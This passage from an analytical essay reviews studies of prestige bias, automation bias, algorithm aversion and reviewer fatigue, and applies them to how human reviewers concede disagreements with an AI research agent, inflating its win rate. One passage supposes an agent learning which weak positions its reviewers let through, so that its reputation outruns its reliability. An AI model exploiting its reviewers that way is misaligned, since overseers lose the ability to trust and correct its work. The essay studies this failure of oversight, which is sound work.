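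Reviewers of scientific papers make judgements much like those of an AI's reviewer, and Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested how much an author's name affects those judgements. They used a finance paper by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, who worked at the same institute. Smith had won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both also helped run the experiment. Nobody had posted or presented the paper, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it.

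A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. The main comparison uses the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author. After agreeing to review the paper, they received a copy with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended "reject" | Recommended "accept" or "minor revision" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
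| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

The rest recommended a major revision. At this journal, a paper that got through the first round had a 93% chance of eventual publication, so whether a reviewer recommended rejection mattered a great deal.

Reviewers also answered six standard questions, such as whether the information was new and whether the data supported the conclusions. Ratings on all six were higher with Smith's name than with no name. Ratings on three were significantly lower with Inoua's name than with no name, including those on the question about the data, although every copy contained the same data.

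Reviewers might reasonably give the name some weight, because they can't see from a manuscript how carefully the authors handled their data, and an author's history is some evidence about that. But the name also changed their ratings of whether the figures and tables were appropriate, which they could see for themselves. Huber and colleagues think reviewers consciously or unconsciously assumed that a prominent researcher's paper was good, which they compare to the halo effect. They consider flattery an unlikely explanation because the authors would not learn who wrote the reports.

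Names also influenced who agreed to review. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they accepted were milder than those who found out later. Among the reviewers who knew from the start, the penalty for his name was no longer statistically significant. If a lab lets its staff choose which agents to review, each agent's reviewers may already be the people who think well of it.

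This is the cleanest evidence for premise 4, since the work was identical and only the name changed. But the experiment used one paper in one field, with an unusually large gap in fame between the two names. Because there was no correct verdict to compare the reports with, it can't show whether Smith's name led reviewers to overlook real faults or Inoua's led them to imagine some. In terms of the model, it doesn't separate a from c.

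### Famous authors at a computer science conference

An experiment with 500 papers gives an idea of how large the effect is in ordinary reviewing. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly divided the reviewers for a conference on web search and data mining into two groups, only one of which saw the authors' names and affiliations. Each paper went to two reviewers from each group. They defined a famous author as one with at least three earlier papers at the conference and at least 100 papers overall, and 81 of the submissions had one.

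Tomkins and colleagues measured a paper's quality by the blind reviewers' ratings. For papers of equal quality, having a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 when the reviewer could see the names. Having an author from a top university multiplied the odds by 1.58, and having one from a top company multiplied them by 2.10. For a paper of average quality with no other advantage, a famous author would raise the chance of a positive review from about 14% to about 21%.

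The two groups had similar average scores. Seeing the names changed which papers benefited but didn't make reviewers more generous overall.

The rough measure of quality weakens this result. Two blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.38. If famous authors' papers are better than two blind reviews can show, even an unbiased reviewer would tend to rate those papers above their measured quality, and the analysis would count this as bias. The reviewers had also bid for the papers they wanted, so someone who saw the names may have picked a paper because they knew the author's work, while a blind reviewer picked it for its topic. A later paper, *The role of author identities in peer review*, refers readers to published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

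Tomkins and colleagues also describe a notorious earlier test by Peters and Ceci, who took twelve papers by authors from prestigious institutions and, with the authors' permission, resubmitted them to the journals that had published them, under invented names and institutions. Only 3 of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine papers went through a full review, and the journals rejected eight of them, often for serious methodological flaws.

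Some of those rejections may have had nothing to do with the names, because reviewers often disagree about the same paper. When the machine learning conference NIPS sent some submissions through two separate review processes, the results implied that a second committee would accept only 38–64% of the papers the first accepted. Okike and colleagues made a better comparison by sending reviewers the same invented study with or without the names of its supposed authors, two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. The reviewers who saw the names were significantly more favourable.

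### Umpires whose errors a camera can check

None of these studies can show which verdicts were mistakes, but a camera can show when a baseball umpire has made one. When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box over home plate. If it did, he should call a strike, which helps the pitcher. If not, he should call a ball, which helps the batter.

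Kim and King (2014), in *Seeing Stars*, compared 756,848 of these calls from the 2008 and 2009 seasons with the pitch locations recorded by ballpark cameras. They measured a pitcher's status by how often fans, players and managers had selected him for the All-Star Game, an annual exhibition match.

| Pitcher | Real balls called strikes | Real strikes called balls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No All-Star selections | 12.8% | 18.9% |
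| Five All-Star selections | 14.9% | 17.2% |

A strike called on a pitch outside the zone is like a false concession, so the first column corresponds to c and the second to 1 − a. For a pitcher with no All-Star selections, a/c is 81.1/12.8, or about 6.3, and for a five-time All-Star it is about 5.6. A called strike is therefore slightly weaker evidence that the pitch was in the zone when a star threw it. Umpires also missed fewer of the stars' true strikes, so part of the effect of status was to correct errors.

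Star pitchers might be better at finding spots that umpires misjudge, so Kim and King compared pitches of the same type, in the same area, called by the same umpire at the same stage of the batter's turn. All-Stars still had 6.7% higher odds of a mistaken strike, and those with five or more selections had 24% higher odds. The effect of a single selection was too small to distinguish from zero.

A pitcher's track record also mattered. Four balls give the batter a walk to first base, so a pitcher who has allowed few walks has a reputation for control. Status helped these pitchers most, and it made no detectable difference for pitchers who had walked about 15% of the batters they faced. Umpires seem to have been most generous when a pitcher's fame and his history of throwing strikes led them to expect another strike.

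A mistaken strike reduced the number of bases the batter gained by 0.067 on average and raised the pitcher's team's chance of winning by 0.3 percentage points. A pitcher who gets such calls will have better statistics, which help him become an All-Star. Kim and King didn't measure how much one mistaken call raises the chance of the next, but they found evidence that a pitcher's reputation brings him favorable mistakes and that those mistakes improve his results.

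Leniency may also change how the favoured party behaves. Kim and King point out that a star does best by throwing at the edge of the strike zone or outside it. They quote the former pitcher Bob Gibson, who said that once umpires called a strike on a pitch a few inches outside, the eight-time All-Star Greg Maddux would throw to the same spot again or try half an inch further out.

An AI agent that developers train or select for winning disagreements could similarly learn which weak positions its reviewers let through. Its q would then fall while its reputation stayed strong. If q in the model fell from 50% to 40%, the win rate would settle at 69%, well above the 55% that the better agent won in round one.

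A columnist in Fox Sports' *Numbers don't lie* argued that the estimated overall rate of wrong calls, about 14%, is probably too high, partly because of problems with the cameras' calibration. This shouldn't much affect the comparison between pitchers unless the cameras were less accurate for stars. The effect of status is small, at about two mistaken strikes per hundred pitches outside the zone. But the umpires knew that the league was checking their calls against the cameras and had strong incentives to be accurate, while reviewers of AI research seldom work under that kind of check.

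### Telling people how accurate an AI is

The studies above concern human reputations, and people may respond differently to a number attached to a machine. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019). Laypeople made predictions, saw a machine learning model's predictions and could then change their answers. The researchers varied both the model's claimed accuracy and the accuracy people observed.

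The model's claimed accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected how often they changed their answers to match the model's. The effect of the claimed accuracy also depended on the observed accuracy. A win rate that a lab shows its reviewers is a similar claim about accuracy, so the result supports premise 4. It also suggests that experience can correct a misleading figure when people get to see the right answers. In disputes over whether a test captures the kind of deception that matters, reviewers may never see the right answers, which would leave them no observed accuracy to compare with the claimed figure.

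The model in this experiment only gave predictions. A research agent also argues for its position, and its reviewers are specialists who can examine the argument. Specialists might pay less attention to a headline figure, or they might use it to decide which arguments to examine. The 2019 results don't show which they would do.

### Small effects and disappointed expectations

Some good studies have found little or no effect of prestige. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists from six disciplines to rate abstracts, varying whether the author came from a high-status or a lower-status country and university. They found only weak evidence that the status of either affected the ratings. They had preregistered the experiment, fixing their plan in advance, and it was much larger than Huber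 and colleagues'.

An older trial by Rebecca Blank, which Tomkins and colleagues summarise, randomly assigned 1,498 economics papers to reviewers who either knew or did not know who the authors were. Knowing made no significant difference to authors at the top or bottom institutions, but those in the middle did better when reviewers knew who they were, which a simple preference for prestige wouldn't predict. Tomkins and colleagues also mention a database conference that began to hide authors' names in 2001. One analysis found that the acceptance rate of senior authors had not changed, while another applied a more standard statistical test to the same data and found that it had.

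These results may differ because a university is only a weak clue to the quality of one person's work, while a name like Vernon Smith's brings a whole career to mind. An agent's win rate is more like the personal name because it describes that agent's own past disagreements. But this explanation is a guess made after seeing the results. *The present and future of peer review*, an overview of the field, describes such biases as highly sensitive to context.

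A good reputation might even count against an agent when it fails, because people who expect better of an expert may judge a mistake more harshly than the same mistake by a beginner. The model doesn't include this effect. In a log of 50 disagreements, one more loss lowers W by 2 points and therefore c by only 1, but a reviewer who finds that a trusted agent got a control condition badly wrong may react far more strongly.

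Suppose the whole team is so disappointed that c drops back to 20% for one round, which returns the win rate to 55%. If no other error comes to light, the win rate rises to 69% in the next round and 72% in the one after that, back above the agent's earlier 70%. Harsh judgement keeps a record accurate only if people keep discovering errors, and false concessions usually go undiscovered.

### Putting the observed effects into the model

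The model sets s, the strength of the reviewers' response, at 0.5. To compare this with the studies, we can let the difference that a strong reputation made to favourable verdicts in each study stand in for s. The table uses the 50% agent, whose win rate starts at 55%. For the finance paper, any recommendation other than "reject" counts as favourable.

| Comparison | Difference in favourable verdicts | Settled W |
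| --- | --- | --- |
| Umpires: no All-Star selections or five | 2 points | 56% |
| Conference reviewers: no famous author or one | 7 points | 57% |
| Finance reviewers: no name or the laureate's | 26 points | 63% |
| Finance reviewers: the novice's name or the laureate's | 43 points | 70% |
| The invented figure | 50 points | 73% |

These translations are rough, and they treat going from an unknown to a star as going from a 0% to a 100% win rate. The umpires' figure counts only verdicts that were definitely wrong, while the others include some favourable verdicts that the work deserved. Even so, the invented figure is higher than any in these studies, and in two of the four comparisons the record barely changes.

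The best comparison probably depends on the question in dispute. When an experiment will soon show who was right, reviewers are in much the same position as the umpires, and their deference to a good record should raise it by only a point or two. The finance reviewers had to judge whether an argument held up, with no prospect of an official answer. Disputes about what an alignment experiment means are closer to that, and in them the same agent's record could rise by 8 to 15 points without the agent becoming any more reliable.

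## Deference to automated advice

In the model above, reviewers conceded 20% of the disagreements in which the agent was wrong, before it had any record. Some of these early false concessions could come from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. This bias could benefit an agent in its first week, before it has had time to build a reputation.

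Automation bias produces commission errors, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. Suppose the agent in the control dispute states that the untrained model is an adequate control, and the reviewer drops her sound objection because she assumes the software has worked this out properly. She has made a commission error, and the lab logs a win for the agent. Suppose instead that the agent lists the experiment's possible weaknesses but leaves out the control, and she checks only the listed items. She has made an omission error, and the log has no entry because nobody disagreed.

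Psychologists first studied these errors in aviation. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task, with or without a computer aid that was usually right. People without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events it didn't flag, and followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and fully reliable instruments. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the field in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

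Later experiments, many of them in medicine, have measured how much wrong advice from an AI misleads professionals. Estimating a or c from such an experiment requires knowing what the expert thought before seeing the AI's answer. A radiologist who sees the AI's rating first and goes along with it has been influenced, perhaps strongly, but has not conceded a disagreement.

### Experts who see the AI's answer first

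*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises the results of a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale while seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made this rating wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

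These gaps combine the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice. Without AI, the inexperienced radiologists would presumably have scored between 19.8% and 79.7%, so the wrong ratings lowered their scores by less than 60 points.

People also make some of the same mistakes as an AI without seeing its answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a trial that measured this overlap. When physicians could see the AI's wrong suggestion, they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the researchers hid the AI's wrong suggestion, physicians still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant.

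The radiologists might have followed a colleague's rating just as readily. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether the source of advice matters by showing 1,339 Greek teachers a wrong mark and randomly varying whether it supposedly came from a colleague or an algorithm. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The exercise deserved an 8 in some cases, where four answers were right, and a 2 in the others, where only one was. The teachers then gave their own marks.

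When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.39 points from the correct mark on average if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.59 points away if they thought an algorithm had. That is a difference of about 14%. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county, the estimate was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference, though this estimate is so imprecise that it doesn't rule out an effect just as large. (A combined analysis did find that the label mattered more for harsh marks.)

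A teacher who left the suggested mark of 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. When a colleague's name was on this harsh mark, teachers were still off by almost 1.5 points, although the list in front of them showed which answers were right. The algorithm label made the error only slightly larger. Having a suggested mark at all may therefore have mattered more than its source, but no group marked the exercise without one. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, described by Roy and colleagues, wrong advice likewise made clinicians less accurate whether it was labelled "AI" or "human expert".

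Goulas and colleagues attribute the harsh-mark effect mainly to the algorithm's perceived ability. Their data fit this explanation poorly, because teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and generous marks. The teachers also gave these ratings after they had marked the exercise. The effect on the marks doesn't depend on the explanation, since the labels were assigned at random. But it may not carry over to the control dispute, because the agent there argues for the less demanding standard, which is more like a generous mark than a harsh one.

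### Feedback that fails to correct the AI

Reviewers should trust an AI less once outcomes contradict it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether this happens in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

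The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works | Drug does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
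| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for the "highly sensitive" | 70 | 68 |
| Average rating for the "less sensitive" | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The labels affected what evidence the physicians collected. In the first experiment they left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated on average, so they had little to compare the recoveries with. This lack of comparison can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment they left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated and still rated a useless drug 47 out of 100. But something similar happens after a false concession. Once the reviewer approves the experiment as it stands, nobody runs the control on unrelated text, and she never sees the result that would have supported her.

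This experiment differs greatly from a disagreement, because the physicians saw the AI's label first and knew nothing about the disease. Vinas and colleagues accept that relying on the label may have been reasonable then. The physicians' ratings at the end, after 60 outcomes, are harder to defend.

### Experts who judge first

*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* reports an experiment in which family doctors deferred to a fictitious AI even after making their own diagnoses. They diagnosed skin lesions, saw the AI's output, and then diagnosed the lesions again. When the output was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, and the share of correct management plans fell by 29. The doctors' confidence nevertheless rose by 5.7 points.

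Pathologists deferred much less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimates, which were highly accurate for about half the images and substantially wrong for the rest. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test.

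In 67 of the 560 judgements, an expert moved to the AI's side of the 25% line. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. Those 38 produce the paper's "7% automation bias rate", which is similar to the 6–11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. The rate is not an estimate of c, because the 560 judgements include those in which the expert and the AI agreed. Calculating c would require dividing the 38 by the number of disagreements in which the AI was wrong, which the paper doesn't give. If a lab had logged the 67 changes as wins for the AI, the AI would have been right in only 43% of them. The experts' estimates still became more accurate on average with the AI's help, so a tool can improve the work overall even when most of the concessions in its record are false.

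An experiment on ear disease gives enough detail to estimate q, a and c. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 clinicians to sort 100 images into three categories (two diseases, or neither), then repeat the task three months later with an AI's answers. The clinicians' first diagnoses differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 cases. They adopted the AI's answer in 395 of these, and it was correct in 379.

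The paper doesn't report how often the AI was right when a clinician rejected its answer. Because there were three categories, both could be wrong. The AI misclassified only 5 of the 100 images, however, which is enough to work out a range for each quantity:

| Clinicians | Disagreements | W | q | a | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professors | 76 | 66% | 80–83% | 76–79% | 13–15% |
| Senior residents | 187 | 84% | 87–90% | 90–94% | 20–26% |
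| Junior residents | 236 | 80% | 89–93% | 82–85% | 36–53% |
| All | 499 | 79% | 87–90% | 84–87% | 25–33% |

The AI's record was too low in every group. Across all 499 disagreements, clinicians wrongly conceded to the AI in 16 cases and rejected its answer in at least 55 cases in which it was right. They still followed it in at least a quarter of the cases in which it was wrong. A lab with this record would have underestimated the AI and not known that c was so high.

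This AI was more accurate than the clinicians, an advantage that a research agent may not have over its reviewers. It diagnosed 95% of the images correctly, while the clinicians' first diagnoses were right 54% to 79% of the time, depending on seniority. The researchers had also kept only images on which two specialists agreed, which probably removed the hardest ones. In alignment research, reviewers may know as much as the agent does, and many disputes are about questions on which specialists disagree.

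Some changes of mind may have had nothing to do with the AI, since the two sessions were weeks or months apart. The ear clinicians abandoned a correct first diagnosis 33 times when the AI agreed with it, which can't be deference. The same inconsistency between sessions probably accounts for some of the pathologists' 38 errors, especially on images close to the 25% line. In a real disagreement, the reviewer has just stated her objection and knows she is withdrawing it. She may be more reluctant to do that than to change an answer she gave months ago.

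### Advice that people discount

People also reject good advice from machines. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. They had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. Roy and colleagues cite work by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human experts with the same error rate.

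Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it "algorithm appreciation". Laypeople gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from people. Research of this kind often uses a measure called the weight of advice,

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees an AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If the advice is as good as her own estimate and independent of it, 0.5 is about right. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people usually give advice a weight of only about 0.3, while the average for algorithms in Logg's work was about 0.45. By that standard, people can prefer algorithms to human advisers and still give their advice too little weight.

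The pathologists gave the AI's estimates a weight of 0.44. The weight was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than they had been and 0.30 when it was further away, so they could partly tell good advice from bad. The contrast may exaggerate this ability, because an expert whose first estimate was far off would tend to do better on a second try, which would bring her closer to an accurate AI estimate even if she ignored it.

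Under-reliance also occurs among specialists and in ordinary clinical work. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians in Kenya ignored many of a system's useful recommendations and said they had lost confidence in it after responses that didn't fit.

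Aversion lowers a, the rate at which reviewers concede when the AI is right, and so makes the record too low. The 80% agent from the earlier example won 75 of 100 disagreements with a at 90% and c at 15%. If distrust reduced a to 60%, it would win only 51, and it would have been right in 32 of its 49 losses. Distrust would probably reduce c as well, but the agent wins only 3 of the 20 disagreements in which it is wrong, so it would still win 48 with c at zero.

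Aversion and automation bias can also offset each other in an agent's win rate while both still cause wrong decisions. Suppose an agent is right in half of its disagreements, and reviewers concede 60% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Its win rate W is 50%, equal to its reliability q, so a lab that only compared the two would find nothing wrong. But 40% of the agent's wins are false concessions, and reviewers reach the wrong outcome in 40% of all disagreements.

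### When people defer too much and when too little

These results are compatible because the experiments differed in what people could see. In the forecasting experiments, people watched a model miss particular targets. The Kenyan clinicians received individual responses that were visibly flawed. The physicians treating the invented disease never saw the AI make an obvious mistake, since any single patient might or might not recover. They could detect the problem only by comparing recovery rates across dozens of patients. People seem to lose trust quickly after errors they can see one at a time, and slowly or not at all after errors that appear only when many cases are compared.

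If reviewers of AI research behave the same way, they will trust an agent less after its code crashes than after it chooses a weak control, because a crash is obvious and they may never notice the weak control. They would then be too sceptical on questions that experiments soon settle, and too deferential on questions of interpretation. No experiment here tests this directly.

People's confidence in their own judgement also affects how much they defer. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight. The researchers told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that this was mostly because people overestimated the accuracy of their own information, and less because they underestimated the AI. The pathologists showed a similar pattern on a small scale, with those who had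 been more confident when working alone relying slightly less on the AI.

The fact-checkers also made less effort when the AI was confident. The same person can therefore give an AI's answer too little weight when she has her own evidence, but fail to gather that evidence when the AI sounds sure. In the control dispute, the reviewer conceded without running the extra control because it would take two days. If she had run it, she would probably have defended her result stubbornly. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues review, the effort of checking may be one cause of automation bias, and shortage of time can add to it.

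Most of these systems gave little more than a label, a category or a number. A research agent also answers objections, which might make its errors easier to spot or its wrong positions harder to resist.

### Whether expertise protects

Experience reduced deference in several of the experiments. When the AI's rating was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, although they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The pathologists with over 15 years of experience relied on the AI less than those with under five, by roughly 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

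Other results are less encouraging. The physicians who misjudged the invented drug did about the same as internet volunteers in an earlier version of the experiment. The algorithm label clearly affected the Greek teachers who had postgraduate degrees and those who rated themselves good with technology. It had no detectable effect on teachers without these advantages, though the differences between groups are uncertain. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Povyakalo and colleagues in which cancer detection software slightly helped the weakest readers of mammograms but lowered the six best readers' detection rate by 14.5 percentage points.

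Experts can also be too slow to concede. Logg and colleagues found that professional forecasters gave an algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. The ear professors conceded in at most 15% of cases where the AI was wrong, but they rejected its answer in more than a fifth of cases where it was right. Senior residents, who conceded more often, ended up more accurate than the professors, at 93.8% against 89.7%.

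A professor's concession was nevertheless better evidence that the AI was right. The multiplier a/c was about 5 or 6 for professors and only about 2 for junior residents, although the professors made only two false concessions, so their figure could easily be far off. The same AI had a win rate of 66% against professors and 84% against senior residents. It was right slightly less often when it disagreed with a professor, but that explains less than half of the gap. If a lab assigned more senior reviewers to an agent, the agent's win rate could therefore fall sharply with no change in the agent, and it could rise again if the lab gave the work back to junior staff.

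## Fatigue, workload and rare errors

A reviewer who defers to a machine or a famous name believes that the other side is probably right, but reviewers can also concede without believing this, to save time. Accepting a technical point takes a second, while contesting it properly can take an hour, because the reviewer has to reread the argument, check the citations and write a reply. In the control dispute, the extra run would have taken two days, and eleven other items were waiting.

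### Forty disagreements and time for ten

Suppose a reviewer and an agent disagree forty times a day, and she has time to examine ten of these cases properly. The agent is the 80% agent from the earlier example, so it is wrong in eight of the forty. When she examines a case, she concedes at the same rates as its reviewers did there (a = 90%, c = 15%). She picks the ten cases at random and approves the other thirty unread. Her overall c is then

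c = ¼ × 15% + ¾ × 100% = 79%.

About six of the day's eight errors get through. If she had time for all forty cases, only about one would. The result depends heavily on what she does with the thirty cases she can't examine:

| The other thirty cases | a | c | W | Wins in which the agent was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She finds time to examine them | 90% | 15% | 75% | 96% |
| She approves them all | 98% | 79% | 94% | 83% |
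| She goes by first impressions | 90% | 49% | 82% | 88% |
| She rejects them all | 23% | 4% | 19% | 96% |

(The third row assumes that on first impressions she concedes 90% of the time when the agent is right and 60% when it is wrong.)

The last row shows that a shortage of time inflates the record only where approval is the easy option. If unread items stayed blocked, the agent's record would be far too low. But a blocked agent does no work, so a lab under pressure will probably prefer to let unread items through.

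The record also rises with the number of disagreements. If they double to eighty a day and she still examines ten and approves the rest, c rises to 89% and W to 97%. This happens even if she doesn't know the agent's win rate, so it adds to the effect in the feedback model.

She can do better by choosing carefully which ten cases to read. If six of the eight errors are among them, c falls to 36%. Logging the thirty unread cases as unresolved would return the win rate to about 75%, but the record would then show that she had not examined three-quarters of the items she signed off.

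*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers from routine work, which would give this reviewer time for more than ten cases. It could also widen the gap by producing more work than she has time to check, as it has here.

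### Long watches and repeated decisions

Even a reviewer who has enough time may not stay equally careful throughout. Norman Mackworth, who studied radar operators' lapses for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, had people watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half-hour. Psychologists have since found the same decline in many other monotonous tasks. This decline probably matters most when a reviewer is searching an agent's logs for problems, before any disagreement exists.

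Once she has objected, she has to decide whether to persist, and a long series of decisions may be tiring in itself. The best-known evidence is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), in which Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges on parole boards. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end. After a meal break the rate returned to about 65%. The researchers' explanation was that judges worn down by repeated decisions fall back on the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

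That same year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the cases did not come in random order. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before taking a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who win less often, tended to come last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings take longer. Judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break would therefore end their sessions with short, unfavourable ones, and his simulations showed that this could produce much of the drop. That year, 23 laboratories jointly tested the underlying theory, that self-control runs down with use, and found almost no effect.

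The fall from 65% to nearly zero is therefore not a believable measure of tiredness. In a 2014 study of about 22,000 visits to doctors for respiratory infections, Jeffrey Linder and colleagues found a smaller effect. The odds that a doctor prescribed antibiotics were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a session than in the first, though the patients may also have differed from hour to hour. Prescribing is often quicker than explaining to a patient why antibiotics won't help, much as approving an experiment is quicker than arguing about it. The same increase in odds would raise a reviewer's c from 15% to about 18%, which is small compared with the effect of leaving thirty cases unread.

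Hurry and tiredness may affect the size of mistakes more than their number. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure did not make pathologists abandon correct judgements for the AI's wrong ones more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

### Errors that become rarer

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

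In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that people could tell the two kinds of image apart about as well when targets were rare as when they were common. But when targets were rare, people were less willing to report one, gave up searching sooner, and raised fewer false alarms. A reviewer who changed in this way would concede more often, whether the agent was right or wrong, so both a and c would rise.

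Some of the misses in simple laboratory tasks are slips by people who have got used to pressing "no". Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But the effect also occurs among experts doing their normal work. In a 2013 study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a test set where half of the mammograms showed one. They missed 30% when the researchers mixed the same cases into ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

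An AI that really improves puts its reviewers in this position. The next table applies the 2005 miss rates to 1,000 experimental designs:

| Designs with an error | Errors | Share missed | Errors missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

The total number of missed errors still falls, from 35 to 3, so the improvement is worth having. But each remaining error is about four times as likely to get past reviewers. A lab that measured its reviewers' c when the agent was new and used the same figure two versions later would underestimate how many of the agent's errors now get through. If the lab has also widened the agent's permissions since then, each of those errors can do more damage.

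Developers tend to fix conspicuous errors first, so the errors left for the reviewer to find are probably harder to see as well as rarer. Wolfe and colleagues changed only how often the tools appeared.

Searching a picture differs from judging an argument, and a reviewer in a disagreement has already found something that looks wrong. The rarity of real errors could still affect what she does next. If her last nineteen objections turned out to be mistaken, she may spend two minutes on the twentieth instead of an hour. That is sensible on average, but it can lead her to drop a sound objection.

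### Code review when output doubles

No lab appears to have published a log of disagreements at this scale, but software companies keep detailed records of code review. A developer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, which a colleague usually reads and approves before it is merged.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The company's total volume tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

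The reviewers behaved much like the reviewer with forty disagreements. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%.

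Quality did not visibly decline. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. In the week after an AI-written change, its author was more likely to submit a bug fix, but also more likely to submit a new feature, by almost the same margin.

The lighter review may have done little harm, either because people had been checking more than they needed to or because the automated reviewers caught the faults. Reviewers also weren't more lenient with the AI's code. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes were as likely as others to get a human review, but they drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging.

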